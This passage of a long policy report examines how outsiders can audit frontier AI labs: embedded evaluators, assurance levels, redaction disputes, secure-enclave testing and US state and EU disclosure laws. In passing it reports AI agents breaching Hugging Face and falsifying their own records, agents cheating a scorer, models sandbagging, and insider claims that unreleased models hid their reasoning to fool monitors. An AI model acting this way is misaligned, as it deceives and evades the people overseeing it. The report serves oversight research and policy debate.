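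OpenAI's promise of disclosure standards, by contrast, came the day after outsiders exposed the wiki incident. OpenAI had already decided not to publish the incident, so it probably would not have made the promise that weekend if outsiders hadn't exposed it.

The reasons for the September appeals for a slower pace are less clear. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, less than eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and eight days after the wiki report. The essay called for slowing improvements in capability without halting training. The incidents gave the argument a concrete example of models acting outside their developers' control. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that, in the same week, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" and that an unreleased model had proved one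 of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The labs knew about this progress before the public did, and might have called for a slowdown because of it alone.

Governments could respond only to what they had heard about. Australia set up a task force, ordered a rapid review and considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. The breach also strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorised computer access.

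Disclosing the Hugging Face incident also exposed OpenAI to a lawsuit from a nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit. Companies will take such lawsuits into account when deciding whether to publish their next incident, which strengthens the case for requiring the same disclosures from every lab.

### What employees told Axios

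Labs, victims and outside researchers published accounts of the incidents above. Employees also spoke to Axios for its 24 November report on the debate over keeping future models internal. They disagreed about releases. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, they also described unreleased systems that concealed how they reached their answers or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. They said the systems had been difficult or even impossible to control in some tests.

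The sources also criticised their employers. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a sceptical summary, mentions several employees who thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that some feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

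There are good reasons to take these accounts seriously. The sources came from two competing companies, and Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that some thought the problems could still be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Neither company's published reply denied the claims about the models, and both companies said they might slow releases. The warnings are also unlikely to have been advertising for powerful products. Anthropic had gone public five days earlier, and employees who owned shares had little to gain from suggesting that it could not control its models.

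Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell how many ran the tests themselves and how many heard about them from colleagues. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the views of the two dozen or more sources may not reflect typical opinion.

The best public evidence does not settle the claim about hidden reasoning. Wijk and colleagues searched the July transcripts for agents planning to disguise their chains of thought to fool the scorer. They found none, and many agents wrote openly about cheating. But those transcripts came from two models, and Axios' sources were describing the most advanced internal systems four months later. The sources' accounts are strong evidence that people close to the work were seriously alarmed, but weaker evidence of how often the models deceive their monitors.

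Members of Congress reacted within hours. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Testimony would let lawmakers ask which models had concealed their reasoning, in which tests and how often.

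## Can outsiders check a lab without its secrets leaking?

An outsider could check whether a lab's unreleased models hide their reasoning, but would need the models, their raw chains of thought and the test records, all of which a rival would also want. How much a lab has to reveal depends on which claim the outsider is checking.

### Five degrees of access

Anyone with an account can test a lab's claims about what customers get from a released model, for example that it refuses to explain how to make nerve gas. Such tests leak nothing that competitors couldn't collect for themselves. But a refusal doesn't show whether the model has the knowledge to answer. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most outside assessments still relied on public products and public information.

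If the lab switches off a model's safeguards, an evaluator can find out what the model can do. This is the way to test a claim such as "this model could not help a beginner make a biological weapon", preferably before release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Such evaluators learn about new abilities and launch plans. If they work with the safeguards off, anyone who stole their login could also use the model without safeguards.

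Raw chains of thought help evaluators check claims about why a model behaves as it does, such as whether it noticed it was being tested. The labs that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* let METR read the raw chains of thought of their most capable internal models. Rivals could use the same text for distillation, which means training their own models to imitate it, so an evaluator's stored transcripts could be worth stealing.

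An evaluator with access to the weights on the lab's own machines can examine what happens inside the model or train it a little further. Extra training can reveal an ability that a model was hiding by answering badly on purpose. It also shows what a thief could do by retraining a stolen copy. Apollo Research, an evaluation group that helped write "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits", argues that such methods give more confidence in a model's safety than questions and answers alone. The weights never have to leave the building, but the evaluator may learn how the lab designed the network, which is an algorithmic secret.

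The deepest level of access also includes staff, internal documents and training records. An evaluator needs these to test claims about the company, such as that its monitors cover every internal use of a model or that training never rewarded deception. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. The same records contain training methods and plans, which an evaluator could leak from memory.

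Even deep access doesn't guarantee a right answer. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warns that it is very hard to generalize test results beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks the problem gets worse when evaluators test many agents working together instead of a single model.

### How much confidence an audit deserves

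Two auditors with the same access can deserve different amounts of trust, because one may have chosen what to look at while the lab chose for the other. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade the conclusion of an audit as well as the access behind it. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how particular systems behave, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended for frontier AI in general |
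| AAL-2 | More about the company's risks as a whole, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Still more, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a lab claims that an automatic monitor watches every AI agent it runs. An auditor at the first level might test the monitor on sample transcripts and accept the lab's word about where the monitor operates. At the second, the auditor might compare the monitor's records with a list of running agents and interview the engineers. To reach the fourth, the auditor would have to establish that the list is complete and that the lab has no unlisted cluster of machines. That is much harder because it means proving that something does not exist.

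Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see as much as they need under security that satisfies the lab. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, security testers and possible buyers. A possible buyer is the closest parallel, since it may be a competitor that learns the company's secrets and then abandons the deal.

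Another proposal is to have AI summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive for the auditors to read. That looks risky so far. After the Hugging Face investigation, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the analysis agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Greenblatt's team could catch some of the mistakes by going back to the transcripts, but auditors allowed to see only the summary would have no way to do that.

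An audit can also go out of date. A lab can change a model or its monitoring within days, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. The speed of these changes is one argument for keeping evaluators inside the lab.

### From a visit to a desk

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately. The evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day.

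On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. They promised, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Reuters points out that it did not specify how the reviews should work. A company could probably keep the promise by hiring one firm for one narrow test.

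Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic had not yet decided what Faculty could see or how it would report. The choice is a little awkward because Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as one of an evaluator's requirements, and Accenture and Anthropic have been commercial partners since 2025. Compared with a small nonprofit, a large consultancy depends less on any one client but has more to gain from keeping a valuable partner happy.

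METR was the first evaluator to get employee-like access. By 15 October, six of its staff had company computers, office space and access to Anthropic's internal systems. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with banks works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said large banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, whereas six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

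Bank examiners also differ from METR in that they work for the state, so a bank can't choose or dismiss them, and the law entitles them to see its records. METR is allowed to publish much more than they do, since their reports on individual banks are normally confidential. Even good access doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. METR can tell the public about a problem, which may embarrass Anthropic into fixing it, but it cannot order Anthropic to do so.

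### The dispute over who controls the report

While Anthropic and OpenAI were promising independence in public, they were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The labs feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would take knowledge to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened.

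Anthropic replied that the account did not describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

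These replies don't rule out the sources' account. A lab that can redact anything confidential doesn't need to approve the whole text, because it decides what is confidential. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

Evaluators had set out their minimum conditions in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. Evaluators need that protection because a lab can punish them simply by not inviting them back. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

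Anthropic's three-tier system gives outside evaluators some protection but also an incentive to please the company. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. Only METR is in the third, which adds employee-like access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards, so SecureBio must write its review knowing that the company will judge it.

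Employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company had fired them over their communication with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this description and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Whoever is right, employees would probably think of the firings when deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question.

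### The arrangements in December

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit, studies how models behave. Goodfire, a company, studies what happens inside them, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe their terms, which differ a good deal from METR's terms at Anthropic.

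| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Permanent, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Models and records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Code, training data, training records and intermediate versions, for agreed models, periods and questions | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
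| Staff | Employees may talk to METR as to a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories | Apollo writes its own conclusions; OpenAI can remove confidential evidence | Transluce controls its report but can publish results on released models only |

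Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticises the lack of access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff write to each other. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This rule makes private interviews difficult, though METR had proposed in October that labs allow them.

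METR's work at OpenAI is narrow too. In its first assessment, METR will look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning. METR can decide what to investigate within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR had proposed something broader. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the four projects but observes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also reports that the three dismissed researchers regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

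Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records. But if that week falls outside the agreed period and OpenAI declines to confirm the remark, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI exclude inconvenient facts that Apollo cannot establish independently.

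OpenAI argues in its defence that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It has some evidence for this, since Transluce and OpenAI both intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, and Transluce will report publicly which of its requests for more access OpenAI declined. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) also reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it was unfavourable.

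As of December, Anthropic is much closer than OpenAI to what both companies promised in September. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots will run into 2027, so nobody can judge the pilots by their reports yet. Both labs can still end the arrangements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, and such a law could take that choice away from the labs.

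### When the warning is also a trade secret

Labs can usually redact their secrets without hiding a danger. If a new training method makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, an evaluator can leave out the method and report that the monitor now catches 60% of bad behaviour instead of 95%. The public then learns how serious the problem is without rivals learning much about how to train a better model.

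Redaction stops working when people need to know the redacted cause to judge the danger. In METR's November study of Anthropic, for example, the company redacted what was driving its speedup. Suppose a lab now works twice as fast as it did six months ago. If the cause was a single purchase of chips, the lab may be no faster in two years than it is today. If the cause was AI that improves the tools for building its successor, the lab's speed might double every six months and reach 16 times today's level by then. The published figure is the same in both cases, and the cause that distinguishes them is what a competitor would most like to know.

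A small panel of experts with no stake in any lab could rule on such redactions, much as judges read secret documents in private to decide whether one side may withhold them from the other. None of the current agreements provides for such a panel. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee belongs to the organisation under examination. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee AI auditors, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, and it might be able to rule on redactions too. Rulings would have to be quick, because a decision after three months is little use if the redacted passage is about a model the lab is training now.

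A statement about what the lab removed is cheaper and needs no new institution. METR and Redwood used one in their report on the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic goes further by letting METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Frequent objections would damage a lab's reputation and might make it more careful. But readers who learn that an important passage is missing still don't know what it says, so they can't prepare for it. A very specific statement can also give the secret away. A rival who read "Anthropic removed our explanation of why training became cheaper" would learn that there is something to find.

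Giving the full report only to the government informs people who may have the power to act, and is probably the best option when the report describes a method that could help attackers. But officials may withhold the report for political reasons, as may have happened with the NIST study of 139 ways around AI safeguards, or may want the technology for themselves. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI board committee, which has access to the company's managers but isn't accountable to voters. Sending the report to both the government and the board committee would be safer than relying on either, though a few more people would know the secret.

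Limits on evaluators' later work make it less likely that an evaluator will carry an idea to a rival, so a lab can show them more, though the public still reads the redacted version. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods when people move between labs and auditors, mainly to prevent conflicts of interest. A rule against working with two labs at once would have greater drawbacks. There are few qualified evaluators, and METR, which now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, is useful partly because it can compare them. Separate teams within METR would reduce the risk of a leak, but the comparison would then depend on what the teams could tell each other.

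For the acceleration case, the most promising combination is for the lab to publish the number, say that it has left out the cause and that the cause matters, and give a full account to someone outside the lab who can order it to slow down. The labs' voluntary arrangements supply the first two, but nobody in them has the power to order a slowdown.

### Running a test that neither side can read

Some leaks are avoidable because the evaluator needs only the result of a test. Evaluators also have secrets to protect. A lab that sees the test questions can train its model on them, and questions about biological weapons may themselves reveal dangerous information. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) examines hardware and cryptographic methods that could protect both sides.

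A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer. The chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine should be unable to read it. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program is running inside. Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions about dangerous viruses and a lab has a secret model. They could proceed like this:

1. Both sides inspect a short program that will put the questions to the model, grade the answers and output only the total score. They compute the program's hash.
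2. The enclave loads the program. The chip signs an attestation containing the hash, and each side checks that it matches.
3. The lab sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions and correct answers. Only the enclave has the keys.
4. The program runs the test, releases the score and a hash of the weights, and deletes everything else.

Suppose the model answers 412 of the 500 questions correctly. The evaluator learns only that score, which is about nine bits of information, while a one-terabyte weight file contains eight trillion bits. The lab learns the score but not the questions. The hash of the weights lets the evaluator check later that the lab tested the model it claimed to test, provided that the evaluator can also verify which weights the lab's other machines are running.

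The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using a small public model in place of a secret one. The trial showed that the steps can work together, but a frontier model needs many chips, all of which have to be protected. Enclaves can also be broken. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that sign attestations. The attack required physical access to the machine, so a lab could forge the attestation if the enclave were in its own data centre, and an evaluator could try to steal the weights if it were at the evaluator's office. The obvious answer is to put the machine somewhere that neither side controls alone.

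Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip. The lab publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It then proves that each answer came from those weights. The lab has to see the question to run the model, so this protects the lab's secrets but not the evaluator's. The proofs are also slow to generate. In 2024, zkLLM, a method from researchers at the University of Waterloo, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 500 questions would take more than five days, and frontier models are far larger.

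Both tools can show that a particular model got a particular score, but not that the questions measure real danger, that the model performed as well as it could, or that the lab has no more capable model elsewhere. They also suit only tests that can be written in advance. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned of the falsified records only after asking for more transcripts. If an enclave releases only an agreed score, an evaluator cannot follow up on a suspicion in this way.

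## What must labs disclose by law, and what may they withhold?

A lab can stop admitting evaluators, but it must still disclose what the law requires. California has required the largest developers to publish safety information since January 2026. New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027, and most leading American labs have signed a European Union code with similar aims. All four sets of rules handle the conflict between oversight and security in roughly the same way, by having labs publish an edited account and give officials some of the rest in confidence.

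### The four sets of rules

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) came first, and New York and Illinois copied most of its definitions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reached its final form in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but signing it is the standard way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act.

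The state laws deal with catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Under all four sets of rules, a lab must write a safety framework describing how it manages such risks, and report on each new model at or around its release.

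| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Published July 2025; EU can fine companies under the AI Act from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Companies that sign, for models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations |
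| What the public gets | Framework; report on each new model with summaries of risk assessments | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What officials get in confidence | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally quarterly; incident reports | Same | Same | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
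| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | Same | Same | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
| Audits | None | None | Yearly, by an independent third party | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions; no compliance audit |
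| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The states' computing threshold is already a problem, because most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below it. Read literally, the state laws do not count those models as frontier models, however capable they are, and do not require a report when they are released. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less willing company could stop. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition, though only the legislature can change it.

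The fines also differ greatly. OpenAI's revenue is running at about $51 billion a year. California's maximum fine for one violation equals roughly ten minutes of that revenue, while three per cent of a year's revenue would be about $1.5 billion.

### Where the redacted passages go

A lab that redacts a published document under the state laws must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full text for five years.

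Of the four regulators, only the EU's AI Office routinely receives whole documents. In California and New York, officials get the internal-use summaries and the incident reports, but no provision requires a lab to send them the passages it cut from its framework. Those passages stay in the lab's files unless the attorney general seeks them. In Illinois, the auditor may see everything unredacted, but the lab sends officials the same redacted audit report that it publishes. The Illinois act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to hold some, but it does not require labs to hand them over.

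The confidential reports are exempt from public-records laws in all three states. The California Legislature said releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The public will instead get yearly reports with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. So few companies are large enough to be covered that officials may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep them anonymous.

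Confidential reporting also works only if the officials who read the reports can understand them and act on them. California sends them to its Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. New York has set up a specialist office inside its financial regulator and charges the labs for the office's costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the regulator may also add reporting requirements without a new law. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests passing confidential reports between states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Other states could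 then benefit from New York's expertise, but keeping copies in more places would increase the risk of theft.

### How much can a lab publish safely?

The California Report, which came out before SB 53, supports the view that labs can disclose a good deal more without helping thieves. Bommasani and colleagues write that the public knows too little about data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release. A lab can describe its practices in all these areas without giving away its weights or training methods. Bommasani and colleagues also draw on the consumer products and energy industries, where they see benefits in combining industry expertise with independent checks of safety claims.

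Security practices are the hardest subject on that list. Suppose a lab hires professional attackers, who reach the servers holding an unreleased model's weights after nine days. The lab can safely disclose that it commissions such tests, but it should not publish the attackers' route while the route still works. Whether to disclose that they got in is less clear. People who worry about a stolen model would want to know, and disclosure would put pressure on the lab to improve, but it might also encourage a criminal group. Intelligence services would learn less from it, since they probably attack leading labs anyway.

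A lab can handle a security weakness the way software flaws are usually handled, by telling officials at once and the public after the repair. But if the weakness would take years to fix, waiting would leave people believing that the weights were safe. In that case, the lab could publish a general statement, for example that its defences would probably not stop a well-resourced state. Google's public description of its security as matching RAND's second level already implies as much. The argument for disclosure therefore covers practices and general results, but not details an attacker could use.

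The state laws avoid this difficulty by requiring less disclosure. A lab must describe in its framework its approach to securing unreleased weights, but it does not have to report how well that approach performed in a test.

### Which incidents count

The state laws require labs to report only "critical safety incidents", which they define narrowly. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. A model deceiving its developer can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the model was trying to get around controls or monitoring, the lab had not designed the test to provoke deception, and the episode showed that catastrophic risk was materially higher.

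If a foreign government copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was injured, these three laws would not require the lab to report the theft. This gap is surprising because much of the case for secrecy rests on the danger of theft. The EU Code, by contrast, gives a lab five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

Most of the incidents that labs disclosed in 2026 would also fall outside the state definition. The false tip in Philadelphia, the wiki posts and the Medicare breach injured nobody. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, because OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records during a test of hacking, not of deception. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the attack showed such a risk.

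The three laws require labs to report certain incidents to the state. None requires a lab to warn an organisation whose systems its model has entered, although data-breach laws may. OpenAI's month-long delay in telling the Australian government would therefore not have broken these three laws.

New York's deadline is better designed than California's in one respect. California's 15 days start when a lab discovers an incident, and a lab could argue that it had discovered nothing until it finished investigating. New York's 72 hours start once the lab knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it could not spend a month investigating before reporting, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

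### Models that never leave the lab

Most disclosure rules applied only once a lab released a product. METR argued in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that this is too late. Somebody can steal a model while the lab is still testing it, an insider can misuse it, and the model may pursue unintended goals on the lab's computers. By the time a test shortly before release reveals a dangerous ability, these risks may have existed for months. METR wanted labs to test earlier and to be more open about their most capable internal models.

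The events of 2026 support METR's position. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had not been released. Anthropic's jump in AI-led research took only about seven months. If a lab used a model internally for nine months and published a report only when it released the model, outsiders could miss a change of that size entirely.

Current state laws require labs to disclose little about models they keep for their own use. Labs never have to publish a report on such a model, because the laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding sharing mainly for development or evaluation. If labs start to hold back their best models permanently, as staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed, the public could know less about the most powerful systems than about the ones on sale.

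A large developer must still explain in its public framework how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send officials a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use. These summaries are usually due every three months. A California lab may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the state, but New York's office must agree to any change. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines.

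The lab decides what to assess, which is the weak point. It must carry out any assessment it promised in its own framework, but a vague framework commits it to little. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about internal models a lab should disclose. The Code calls for a description of how a lab has used a model and expects to use it, including to develop and check other models, but this description is part of the report on a particular model.

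Their proposal would fill this gap with specific questions about capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. It covers any model that does privileged work inside the lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. They would start with four questions that they think would tell outsiders a lot at little cost to the lab:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the lab watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
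2. How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the system that trains its frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

Some of the answers are already public. Anthropic's loss curve partly answers the second question. The company has also disclosed that it tested Mythos Preview for dangerous behaviour for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use, and it is hard to see how a rival could exploit that. The fourth answer would be new and probably the most useful, because a falling share of human review would show that a lab was handing the development of future models over to AI.

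Besides reports every 90 days, Charnock and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Delaney and others that a lab should report whenever a change undermines its published safety case, with a longer report for a bigger change. This would catch a sudden jump in ability between quarterly reports, but only if the lab noticed the jump and admitted that its safety case no longer held.

They take seriously the objection that such reports could speed up the race, so they would keep figures on how labs divide their computing power out of the public reports. If a lab reveals that it has moved much of that power to internal research, competitors may copy it. They also think labs have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can later hold written reports against them. That seems too optimistic where the maximum fine is $1 million. A lab could also avoid lying by writing something too general to be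 false.

### Employees who want to warn someone

Employees can report what a summary leaves out, but until 2024 OpenAI made it costly for them to speak after leaving. *Vox* revealed in May of that year that the company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares and never would. It also released former employees from the promise, except where the promise bound the company too.

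In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and to protect staff who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

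SB 53 partly meets these demands. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who reported every month, and share reports with its directors each quarter, withholding a report from any director accused in it. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

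The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. That law would protect a report that the company had ignored its own framework, because ignoring it is a violation, but might not protect a report of a danger that the framework does not mention.

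The other gap is in who may receive the report. The law lists the attorney general, federal authorities, a covered employee's managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not journalists or outside evaluators. The employees who spoke to Axios in November could not rely on this part of the law, and neither could a researcher dismissed by a lab for talking to an evaluator. The law also does not ban agreements not to criticise a company in public, as long as they leave the official channels open.

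Illinois has copied these protections, including their narrow definition of a covered employee, and added its emergency agency to the list of bodies that can receive whistleblower reports. New York's final act has no whistleblower section. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors and former staff.

One reason to limit protected disclosures is that an employee who can publish any document after declaring it dangerous could expose a training method or an unpatched flaw. But that risk comes from publishing, so it doesn't justify denying an engineer on another team a protected way to contact the attorney general.

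### How fully companies comply

The best evidence on safety frameworks predates the state laws. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and reducing risks, and assigning responsibility for them. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 52%.

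Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, or specified which AI capabilities would lead them to pause development. These omissions matter more now that SB 53 penalises labs for breaking their own frameworks, because nobody can show that a company exceeded a limit it never set. The scores rate the companies' promises against a demanding standard, so a company that scored 10% could still be keeping every promise it made.

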